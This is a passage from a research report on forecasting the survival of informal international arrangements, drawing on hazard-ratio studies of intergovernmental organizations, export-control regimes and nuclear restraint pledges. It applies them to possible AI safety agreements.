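|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals | 1989 | 1998 | 2004 | 9 years |
| Nuclear accidents | January 1985 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 20 months |
| Forests | 1992 | None | None | No treaty after 34 years |

The chemicals procedure became a treaty and the forest principles did not, probably because governments had already tried out the chemicals procedure for three years and broadly agreed on its purpose, while they disagreed about what a forest treaty should do. The political mood of the time cannot explain the difference, because the same summit considered both.

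### The missing denominator

These cases show how a pledge can become a treaty and how long that may take, but not how often it happens. Writers on international law choose the chemicals and nuclear cases because they ended in treaties, and the forest principles are famous because so many governments had wanted a treaty. Textbooks leave out thousands of other pledges that never became law.

Suppose researchers know of 20 pledges that became treaties. The conversion rate is 10 percent if governments made 200 comparable pledges in the same period, but 1 percent if they made 2,000. Researchers can't tell which rate is correct by studying only the 20 successes.

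A proper base rate needs a list of pledges chosen without regard to what happened to them. Researchers would have to record the date of each pledge, follow all of them for the same number of years, and use one rule to decide when a later treaty covers the same subject. Nobody appears to have built such a list for pledges between states, although several existing collections could supply part of it.

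Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University compiled the collection closest to AI. They searched for "soft law" on AI, meaning programs that set expectations governments can't directly enforce, and found 634 published by the end of 2019. According to *Soft law 2.0*, 344 of these were recommendations or strategies, 158 were sets of principles, and only 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans. The list includes both companies' internal rules and principles agreed on by governments. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30 percent of the programs publicly mention a way of enforcing or implementing them.

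The database is a snapshot, so it doesn't record which programs anyone still follows. More than 94 percent of them dated from 2015 or later, so most were under five years old when the search ended. But the list could provide the denominator for a survival rate. Every program on it is now almost seven years old or more, and a researcher could look up all 634, or a random 100, and apply the four questions above. It would be worth doing the same later for newer promises, such as those AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

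The G20's 3,656 commitments could serve the same purpose for treaties. A forecaster could draw 100 at random from the early summits and check whether a treaty on the same subject followed each one within ten years. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 3 percent. The rate is unlikely to be high, because even 5 percent of the whole list would mean that treaties had followed more than 180 commitments, though some of these might share a treaty.

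Most G20 commitments are single sentences that nobody meant to turn into a treaty, so a detailed code or set of guidelines should have a better chance of becoming one. Until someone counts how often that happens, a forecaster could use the figure for informal bodies, which have about a 5 percent chance of gaining a treaty within ten years. That is a guess by analogy, and the forecaster would need to raise it sharply after a disaster like Chernobyl.

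### Whether binding form improves compliance

If binding promises last longer than voluntary ones, turning a pledge into a treaty should make it last longer. Many officials think so. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that her office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they give the commitment more emphasis. When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on reducing nuclear weapons, Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was committed. Hathaway adds in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that negotiators may want to be able to use domestic courts.

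These examples show what officials believe, but they don't show whether governments comply more. The best-known statistical test concerns an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting payments for trade. Members chose when to accept the rule as binding. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments mostly accepted the rule once they were ready to comply, and that little of the effect remained after accounting for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

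Evidence for the other side comes from the North Sea. The surrounding countries had binding pollution treaties from the 1970s, but made slow progress. In 1987 their ministers made a non-binding promise to cut discharges of nutrients and dangerous substances by about half by 1995. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff concluded in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998) that such promises could achieve more than binding ones, because governments were willing to set clearer and more ambitious goals. This case covers only one region and one kind of problem, and the ministers had the older treaties to build on.

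Governments choose the form of an agreement, which creates the same difficulty for both sides. Treaties will look more effective than they are if governments use them for promises they already intend to keep, and less effective than they are if governments use them where the temptation to cheat is strongest. The second pattern would fit Roger's finding that such cases are less likely to produce informal bodies.

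Sometimes a binding commitment is not possible. The Obama administration insisted on non-binding terms for the Iran nuclear deal and for the emission cuts in the Paris Agreement because it could not have got binding ones through Congress. In such cases, the realistic alternative to a pledge is no agreement, or one without the United States.

The IMF studies justify at most a small increase in expected compliance when a pledge becomes a treaty. A forecaster who expects a larger increase should identify something specific that the treaty adds, such as inspections, penalties or a right to sue in national courts.

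## What makes survival more or less likely

An informal body has roughly a 5 to 15 percent chance of dying within ten years. To place a particular body within that range, a forecaster needs to know which features are associated with survival. Researchers have tested many features, but almost entirely on formal organizations, so any given result may not apply to a body with no treaty and no staff.

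### How to read a hazard ratio

Most of these studies use a Cox model, which compares organizations of the same age and estimates how much each feature multiplies the hazard:

> Hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, such as staff size, coded 1 for large and 0 for small, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The hazard ratio for a feature is e^b. A ratio of 2 means the yearly hazard doubles, 0.5 means it halves, and 1 means no difference. Many articles print only the coefficients, so readers have to convert them. For example, a coefficient of −0.7 is a hazard ratio of about 0.5.

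A hazard ratio compares organizations that have a feature with those that lack it, so multiplying it by the average hazard, which covers both groups, gives the wrong answer. Suppose formal organizations die at 0.7 percent a year on average, half of them have a large staff, and the ratio for a large staff is 0.23. Organizations with a small staff then die at about 1.1 percent a year and those with a large staff at about 0.26 percent. Over ten years, the chance of death is about 11 percent for an organization with a small staff and about 3 percent for one with a large staff.

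The same point rules out any adjustment for lacking a permanent secretariat. No body in IIGO 2.0 has one while it counts as informal, so the death rate for informal bodies already includes whatever harm the lack of one does. Raising the rate because a summit series has no secretariat would count that harm twice.

### Staff

The largest estimate for any design feature is Debre and Dijkstra's for staff size. They divided their 150 formal organizations into those with more than 50 permanent staff, roughly the median, and those with fewer. For 1945 to 2014, the coefficient for death was −2.22, a hazard ratio of 0.11, so a large organization was about one-ninth as likely as a small one to die in any given year. For the whole period since 1815, the coefficient was −1.46, a hazard ratio of 0.23.

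Both estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of 0.02 to 0.59 for the shorter period and 0.07 to 0.80 for the longer one. Only four large organizations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic organization Comecon, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

Missing records may also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizable bureaucracy. A poorly documented organization that employed 80 people before it ended could therefore have been coded as small, which would make small organizations look more fragile than they were.

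Staff could help an organization survive by seeking new money when a funder withdraws. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more. An informal body has no employees to do this, so it depends on a host government or a few committed officials.

The staff result can't be used to distinguish one informal body from another, but it is consistent with the totals for the group. The 1.1 percent a year calculated above for formal organizations with a small staff is within the range of 0.6 to 1.4 percent estimated for informal bodies under different assumptions. A forecaster also shouldn't cut the hazard sharply when an informal body opens a secretariat. The Arctic Council's office had 13 staff, far below the threshold of 50.

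### Enforcement powers, disagreement and flexibility

Debre and Dijkstra analysed replacement separately from death. They found that organizations with stronger institutions, such as arbitration procedures or enforcement powers, were less likely to be replaced (hazard ratio 0.19 for 1945 to 2014), but these institutions had no clear effect on death.

Disagreement among members, measured by the spread of their positions in UN General Assembly votes, made replacement more likely. Each half-point increase in the spread multiplied the hazard of replacement by about 2.4, again with no clear effect on death. One explanation is that governments that can't agree on reforming an organization start again with a new one, as they did when the World Trade Organization took over from the GATT in 1995. The sample has only 16 replacements, so neither ratio is precise.

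Anyone can calculate the spread of UN votes among an informal body's members, but it may not have the same effect as in a formal organization, where members have a treaty and a budget to fight over. Members of an informal body who disagree can send more junior people, or nobody, so disagreement might lead to dormancy or death as well as replacement.

Flexibility should matter most for informal arrangements, since it is a main reason for having them. Debre and Dijkstra scored each founding treaty on whether it allowed withdrawal, amendment and majority voting, and on how loosely it defined the organization's task. The combined score had no significant effect on death (hazard ratio 1.13, 95 percent interval about 0.4 to 3.4), but the data are consistent with flexibility cutting the hazard by more than half or tripling it. The treaties also varied little, since only about a quarter lacked amendment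 or withdrawal clauses. Informal bodies are far more flexible than any of these organizations, so the result doesn't show how that much flexibility affects survival.

Majority voting was a partial exception. Organizations that used it were more likely than others to die when young and less likely to die later, and the coefficients imply that the switch came at around age 12 or 13. Only 12 of the 60 organizations with majority voting died, at an average age of 15, which is too few deaths to justify adjusting a forecast.

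### Membership and subject matter

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni analyzed 561 formal organizations and found that those with more members were less likely to end. European organizations had about seven times the hazard of ending that global ones did, and African and American organizations had about six times. The gap is smaller in the raw totals, where 28 percent of global organizations and 41 percent of regional ones had ended.

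A large membership could protect an organization because more governments have a reason to keep it going and a crisis in one region leaves members elsewhere unaffected. But organizations also gain members when they succeed and lose them when they are in trouble. In this analysis, the last recorded number of members predicted survival, and a forecaster can't know that number in advance.

A later study, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021), deals with part of this problem by counting each organization's members at the start of a period and then looking at which organizations ended during it, with or without a successor.

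| Period | Ended, fewer than 10 members | Ended, more than 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1949 | 40% | 15% |
| 1968–1978 | 15% | 0% |

Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of membership size on survival, but their estimate was too imprecise to contradict these figures. Membership size is the predictor that carries over most easily to informal bodies, because more members means more governments with a stake in a body's survival, whether or not it has a treaty. IIGO 2.0 is poorly suited to testing this because it gives only one membership figure for each body.

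Organizations with a technical subject, such as postal services or scientific standards, were also less likely to end. Across the whole period, the hazard for security organizations was more than twice as high. Governments need postal service even during disputes, and a shared technical standard is hard to abandon.

Technical organizations had a large survival advantage in some crises and none in others. During the Second World War and its aftermath, 16 percent of them ended, compared with 38 percent of other organizations. During the Great Depression, 29 percent of technical organizations ended, compared with 24 percent of the others, possibly because technical organizations ran out of money.

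A technical subject can also become political. The International Copyright Organization had 14 members on four continents when it ended in 1971. Newly independent countries wanted cheaper access to foreign books, and publishing countries refused to weaken their authors' rights. After a conference to settle the dispute, another body took over the organization's work. A forecaster should therefore ask whether members are competing over the subject now, rather than rely on how technical it sounds.

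### The First World War as a check

The First World War offers a simple check on these results because it hit all existing organizations at once, when most were still fairly young. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared the 31 formal organizations that survived the war with the 16 that had ended by 1929.

Organizations that survived had, on average, twice as many members as those that ended, but age made no difference to survival. European organizations were more than four times as likely to end as global ones, and organizations that restricted their membership were three times as likely to end as open ones. Only 11 percent of technical organizations ended, compared with a third of those working on social issues.

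These 47 organizations are also among the 561, so the comparison is not independent evidence. It is still useful because it shows the pattern under a shock that the organizations did not cause. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases.

One exception was an organization founded in 1902 to standardize drug names. It was technical and open to all countries, but it had only nine members when the war began, and its work soon stopped. The commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube were also exceptions. They were small, European and strategically important, but both survived. They provided a service that was hard to replace, and the Danube commission collected its own fees from ships. The victors kept the commissions but changed their membership.

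Having their own income helped other unlikely survivors. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks use to cooperate, survived a call to liquidate it at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference. It could finance itself, and European central bankers lobbied for it. Few informal bodies have an income, but some have a similar group of officials who would want to keep them.

### Overlap with other organizations

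Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, studied 534 formal organizations and found that those whose work overlapped more with that of existing organizations were more likely to survive. He measured overlap by comparing each organization's tasks and issue areas with those of organizations that already existed when it was founded. The estimated chance of survival was 57.5 percent with the least overlap and 89.7 percent with the most.

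Most organizations lie between those two extremes, so the typical difference is much smaller. The figures also describe survival to the end of the data rather than over a fixed number of years. Going from 57.5 to 89.7 percent survival corresponds to a hazard ratio of roughly 0.2.

Overlap improved survival only when the organizations shared members, and only among organizations with many powerful members. Reinsberg attributes this to forum-shopping, in which powerful states keep several organizations open so that they can take each issue to the one most likely to decide in their favor. Organizations that survive this way may not be very active. When less powerful states were in charge of regional economic organizations, overlap was associated with a greater chance of dormancy.

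Reinsberg did not count replacement as death, and weak evidence suggests that replacement is more common in crowded fields. In some of Debre and Dijkstra's models, organizations with more competitors in the same region and policy field were more likely to be replaced, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Forum-shopping should work at least as well with informal bodies, which need few resources to maintain. But a government short of diplomats can also drop an informal meeting more easily than a treaty organization that does the same work. Overlap is therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance that another body absorbs the arrangement, but only a weak reason to lower the chance of death.

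### When members leave

A member's withdrawal is usually a poor predictor of an organization's death. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) are skeptical of a general link in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* Their earlier working paper covers 532 formal organizations from 1815 to 2014. Of the 130 that died, only 12 had a member withdraw beforehand. In the Cox models, the departure of any one state had no significant effect.

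Departures by many members were a worse sign. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that an organization's hazard of dying was about three times as high when a third of its members left as when few or none did. The size of the effect is uncertain, because their printed coefficient of 0.05 per percentage point would imply about five times. Cases in which more than 30 percent left are also rare. In the most extreme case, three-quarters of the members of the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, announced their withdrawal in 1979, and it died the same year. Those withdrawals were how the alliance ended, so they gave a forecaster almost no warning.

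Most surprisingly, the estimated hazard of death fell by about 100 percent when a leading state, defined as the largest economy in its region, left. The suggested explanation is that the departure pushes the remaining members to reform, and that the leading state often comes back.

The data can't support such a strong conclusion. Leading states left in only 39 of the yearly records, and none of the organizations died in the same year. At the average death rate of 0.7 percent a year, the expected number of deaths in 39 records is about 0.3, so there was a 76 percent chance of seeing none even if the departures had no effect. When one group has no deaths, a Cox model gives a ratio near zero and the usual significance tests are unreliable. Two of the organizations died later, including the International Bauxite Association, which closed six years after Australia, the largest producer, left in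 1992.

By 2014, the United States had left 11 of these organizations, none of which had died. It had rejoined five of them, including UNESCO after 19 years. Across all countries, states rejoined after about 40 percent of withdrawals.

The current wave of American departures is much larger. In February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that began a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026, he ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system.

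At least three of the 66 are informal: the Global Forum on Migration and Development, the Global Counterterrorism Forum and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. The full number depends on how "informal" is defined, because several bodies on the list have no founding treaty but have a small support office.

It is too early to know how these departures will affect survival, and a few endings would not prove much. At a rate of 0.7 percent a year, about two of the 66 bodies would have ended within five years even if the United States had stayed. For the three informal bodies, the better early signs are whether each holds its next scheduled meeting, how senior the participants are, and whether other governments also leave.

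The older evidence only partly applies to informal bodies. Leaving a treaty organization usually takes a year or two of notice, which gives the other members time to bargain, while members of an informal body may get no warning. But an informal body also has little or no budget to lose. Until someone tests how well the evidence applies, using yearly membership records such as Roger and Rowan's, a single departure justifies little or no change to a forecast, even if the state is powerful. The departure of a third of the members justifies a large change.

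### Economic crises

An economic crisis gives governments a reason to save money, but it can also make cooperation more useful. *Economic crises and the survival of international organizations* (2024) tests which effect is stronger, using 448 formal organizations between 1970 and 2014, 73 of which died. Its main measure of crisis is the number of currency, banking and government debt crises among an organization's members each year.

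Organizations were more likely to survive when their members had more crises. The effect was strongest for currency crises, which spread easily across borders, and for organizations that dealt with economic matters. The International Monetary Fund is the clearest example. Critics were calling for its abolition in the mid-2000s, but its members expanded its funding after the 2008 crisis.

Organizations with more members tend to have more crises among those members, and they also live longer. This is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the statistical models controlled for the number of members and the result also held with an alternative measure that partly adjusted for size. The period studied leaves out the Great Depression, when many organizations ended. Debre and Dijkstra looked at falling national income instead of crises and found no effect on whether organizations died.

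Informal bodies can also benefit from a recession, as the G20's rise after 2008 suggests. But organizations with narrow, non-economic tasks saw no such benefit, so a recession is not a reason to expect a technical or security body to last longer.

### Cause or sign of commitment

Governments give staff to organizations they already intend to keep, and they join organizations they expect to last. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only that staff and survival are related.

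Organizations with a large staff can die less often even if staff size has no effect on survival. Suppose survival depends only on government commitment. Governments are committed to half of all organizations, and these die at a rate of 0.3 percent a year. They are indifferent to the other half, which die at 1.1 percent a year. If governments give a large staff to 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, organizations with a large staff will die at 0.46 percent a year and the others at 0.94 percent, a hazard ratio of about 0.5.

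Reinsberg measured organizations' features at their founding, which removes one source of error because later success can't have changed those features. Even so, organizations with more founding members were more likely to survive. But founders may join in large numbers because they expect the organization to last, so the number of founding members can still reflect commitment.

Why large staffs and survival go together matters less to a forecaster than to a reformer, because a large staff is a useful sign of survival whether it protects an organization or merely shows that governments care about it. The sign becomes unreliable when someone adds staff specifically to keep an organization alive. If one enthusiastic government paid for a 60-person office to sustain a summit series, the other members would be no more committed than before, so a forecaster should not apply the full ratio.

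### Using the predictors together

These features tend to occur together. Global organizations usually have many members, for example, and both features lower the estimated hazard. Multiplying all the ratios would count the same advantage several times. Since the ratios also come from formal organizations, a sensible limit on their combined effect is to halve or double an informal body's yearly death rate. A 10 percent chance of dying within ten years could then fall to about 5 percent or rise to about 19 percent.

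In the table, the sizes and the strength of the evidence refer to formal organizations.

| Predictor | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence | Can it be observed for an AI arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | Less death | Hazard ratio 0.11 to 0.23 | Moderate; only four large organizations died | Yes, but few have any staff |
| Strong institutions, such as arbitration | Less replacement | Hazard ratio 0.19 | Weak; 16 replacements | Yes, from founding texts |
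| Disagreement among members | More replacement | Hazard ratio 2.4 per half-point | Weak; 16 replacements | Yes, from UN votes |
| Flexible treaty | No clear effect | Hazard ratio 1.13, interval 0.4 to 3.4 | Weak; too imprecise to rule out an effect | No, if there is no treaty |
| Many members | Fewer endings | 15% ended against 40% in 1939–1949 | Moderate; several studies agree | Yes, from lists of participants |
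| Global membership | Fewer endings | About one-sixth the hazard of most regional groups | Moderate; one dataset | Yes |
| Technical subject | Fewer endings | Less than half the hazard of security organizations | Moderate; no advantage in the Depression | Partly; AI safety is both technical and political |
| Overlap with bodies that share members | Less death | Hazard ratio about 0.2 between extremes | Moderate; one study | Yes, with some judgement |
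| One member leaves | No clear effect | Not significant | Moderate | Only if the government announces it or stops attending |
| A third of members leave | More death | About three times the hazard | Weak; few cases | Yes, from attendance |
| A leading state leaves | Unclear | No deaths in 39 yearly records | Very weak | Yes |
| Economic crises among members | Less death, mainly for economic organizations | Varies with the number and type of crises | Moderate; one study | Yes, but probably of little use |

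## Export-control groups and restraint between rivals

The hazard ratios adjust a rate drawn from all informal bodies, most of which require little of their members. An AI safety agreement could require much more, such as refusing to sell or develop a technology. A forecaster can allow for this by narrowing the reference class to the past cases that most resemble the new one.

### When to narrow a reference class

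Narrowing the set of cases makes sense when there is a reason to expect the smaller group to behave differently. The forecaster has to settle on that reason before looking at how the cases ended, because someone who picks cases after seeing the outcomes can get almost any answer. Here the reason is the temptation to cheat, which is much stronger for a promise not to test a weapon than for a yearly meeting.

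The drawback is a smaller sample. If six arrangements have all survived, that is weak evidence that arrangements of their class are durable. If each has a 10 percent chance of ending within ten years, there is a 53 percent chance that all six will last the decade. Even if each has a 30 percent chance of ending, all six will last about 12 percent of the time.

A forecaster can also combine the small class with the large one:

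> Estimate = (endings in the small class + w × rate in the large class) / (cases in the small class + w)

The weight w is how many closely matching cases the large class counts as. It should be low if the small class seems very different from the rest. Nobody can calculate w from a handful of cases, so it is best to try several values.

### Six groups that coordinate export controls

Since 1949, countries that supply sensitive technology have run six main informal groups to agree on what their companies may export. Members list the items that need an export licence. As Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*, the current groups' lists are politically but not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own laws. An agreement to keep advanced AI chips or dangerous models away from terrorists would resemble these groups' arrangements.

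| Group | What it covers | Start | End | Fate | Cause of ending, or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Western exports to the Soviet bloc | 1949 | 1994 | Replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement | End of the Cold War |
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear exports | 1971 | None | Active | Overlap with the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Nuclear and related exports | 1974 | None | Active after a long dormancy | Inactivity from 1978 to 1991; Russian vetoes |
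| Australia Group | Chemical and biological exports | 1985 | None | Active | Few new members |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Missiles and drones | 1987 | None | Active | Russian vetoes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses | 1996 | None | Active | Russian vetoes; reduced American participation |

The Zangger Committee attracts little attention, but it published an updated list in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

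None of the six has gained a founding treaty. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that governments like informality here partly because they may want to publicize the rules on nuclear exports while keeping the information needed to apply them secret. CoCom and Wassenaar are informal in the sense of having no treaty, but both have had small secretariats, so they would not count as informal in IIGO 2.0.

CoCom is the only group that ended. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed to keep restricting exports in the meantime. CoCom closed in March 1994, but governments did not agree on the new group until December 1995, so a researcher who checked in between might have recorded that CoCom had ended without a successor. Wassenaar is also weaker, because it leaves each government to decide on its own exports, whereas CoCom's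 members could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc.

The NSG could have misled a researcher in the same way. Seven supplier countries created it after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and it was largely inactive from 1978 to 1991. A dataset that closed in 1990 and used the ten-year rule would probably have recorded the group as ending in 1978. The group became active again after a 1990 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1992 it adopted controls on civilian goods with nuclear uses. It now has 48 member governments.

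### Groups that survive but agree on less

The NSG, the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar all decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, say Russia's vetoes of additions to the control lists are arguably the groups' most significant problem.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it harder for the groups to reach agreement. In both 2022 and 2023, the NSG and the MTCR failed to agree on public statements after their annual meetings. Brockmann and Héau add that the MTCR's members do not appear to have agreed on a chair for 2024–25. Russia was chairing the MTCR when it invaded. An earlier chapter by Brockmann, also called *The multilateral export control regimes*, describes how most members stopped working with the Russian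 chair while their technical experts kept talking.

Wassenaar has kept meeting too, but its members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and the removal of some temperature sensors. Members also discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, but governments had to adopt these through national and European Union lists. EU ministers were already looking for a way to do this in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

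The Australia Group is a rough comparison because it does similar work without Russia. Its members added four marine toxins to their lists in 2022 and a chemical-weapon ingredient in 2023, and they issued a statement condemning the invasion. But the NSG and the MTCR also made small changes in those years, and the Australia Group may deal with less contested items. The comparison suggests the vetoes reduced output but can't show by how much.

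The blocked groups survive partly because their members would gain little by leaving. Many countries, including non-members, base their export laws on the lists, and the meetings still help governments coordinate controls they then adopt separately. Bromley and Maletta note that proposals for alternative groups have gained little support. The consensus rule may also help, because it makes it hard for the other members to expel the country blocking them.

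American commitment has weakened as well. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Even so, SIPRI (2026) found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle the existing controls.

Forecasters should ask separately whether a body like this will keep meeting and whether its members will agree on major proposals. Wassenaar held its annual meeting in 2025, but its members did not agree on all the major additions proposed since 2022. An AI body that includes rivals and decides by consensus could easily keep meeting while failing to agree on some major proposals.

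### Five promises to hold back

A restraint pledge is a non-binding promise between rivals not to build, test or do something. Unlike an export-control group, which mainly restricts what outsiders can buy, it restricts the parties themselves. The five best-known pledges have lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Pledge | Start | End | Fate | Who left first | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
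| First nuclear test moratorium | November 1958 | September 1961 | Openly broken | Soviet Union | Berlin crisis and military pressure to test |
| Observance of SALT II | June 1979 | November 1986 | Openly abandoned | United States | Alleged Soviet violations and new American weapons |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Autumn 1991 | None | Partly kept | Russia, by the American account | Renewed military interest in short-range weapons |
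| Later nuclear test moratoria | July 1996, for all five powers | None | No open breach | Nobody openly | Not applicable |
| US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft | September 2015 | By November 2018 | Quietly broken, by the American account | China, which denies it | Probably worsening relations and the value of stolen secrets |

In **the first test moratorium**, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced that they would stop nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from tests in the atmosphere, but experts disagreed about whether instruments could detect small underground tests. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again and exploded a bomb two days later. It blamed international tension and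 tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium. The Soviet Union held so many tests that autumn that it must have begun preparing while its pledge was still in force. Two years later, the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

**SALT II** capped long-range missiles and bombers. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments still said they would respect it, and each could count most of the other's launchers by satellite. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions, citing a new Soviet missile and the Soviets' coding of signals from missile tests. That November the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The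 informal arrangement had lasted almost a year past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired if the Senate had approved it.

**The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives** covered short-range nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove such weapons from surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. There were no inspections or required data exchanges, so each side relied on intelligence and the other's word. Both withdrew thousands of weapons. American officials have since accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had moved nuclear weapons to Belarus. Russia had also given Belarus short-range missiles that can carry them. Neither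 government has renounced the initiatives as a whole.

In the **2015 cyber pledge**, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a group of hackers, but it is harder to prove who gave the orders and why. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, though the decline had begun before the pledge. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency publicly accused China of breaking it. If the accusation is correct, the pledge lasted at most about three years, and probably less, because the breach probably came before the accusation.

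### The present test moratoria

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996, but it has not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not. The five countries' testing moratoria are therefore still voluntary, although an international network of sensors already monitors them.

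Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in an October speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that no state is openly violating the nuclear test ban. The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, including a Chinese one in June 2020. Both governments deny testing. Kimball calls the seismic data from the day of the alleged Chinese test inconclusive. International inspectors could visit the site to look for evidence only if the treaty were in force.

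In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or test flights of missiles (Lewis and Stein 2025, in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

Since then the United States has worked on catching violations. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated the kind of hidden test China is alleged to conduct, in which an underground cavity muffles the shock (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The United States is also pushing for reciprocal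 visits to nuclear sites with China, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The moratoria have lasted 30 years without an open breach, but they look weaker than at any time since they began.

### No known limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

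The talks did not take place. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss extending the limits under current conditions. In November, the CSTO, a Russian-led alliance, expressed regret that nobody had put Moscow's proposal into effect, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

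The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a cap, since it has just over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

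There is no publicly known informal limit on American or Russian long-range weapons. Both governments may still be choosing to stay near the old treaty limits, but it is hard to tell, because satellite images show missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and Russia stopped sharing data under the treaty in 2023. SIPRI estimates that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia 1,796 in January 2026. These estimates do not show that either country exceeded the limits, because SIPRI includes weapons stored at bomber bases, while each bomber counted as one warhead under the treaty.

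### How the two classes compare

| Measure | Export-control groups | Restraint pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6 | 5 |
| Ended within five years | 0 | 2 |
| Ended within ten years | 0 | 3 |
| Median life | At least 42 years | About 7 years |
| Years of exposure | 261 | 79 |
| Endings per year of exposure | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The median lifespan for export-control groups is a minimum because five of the six still exist. The sixth was replaced by a successor, which doesn't count as a death under the definition used for informal bodies in general. The pledges ended at about five times the 0.7 percent yearly death rate in the worked example for those bodies. A constant yearly risk of ending describes the pledges badly because they ended early or not at all. It would give each pledge a 17 percent chance of ending within five years, but two of the five did.

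These apparently large differences rest on very few cases. The 95 percent interval for the share of pledges that end within ten years runs from 15 to 95 percent. If the two classes carried the same risk, all three early endings would fall among the pledges by chance about 6 percent of the time. SALT II could reasonably count as completed instead of abandoned, since the promise outlasted the treaty's planned expiry. Counting it that way raises the 6 percent to 18 percent.

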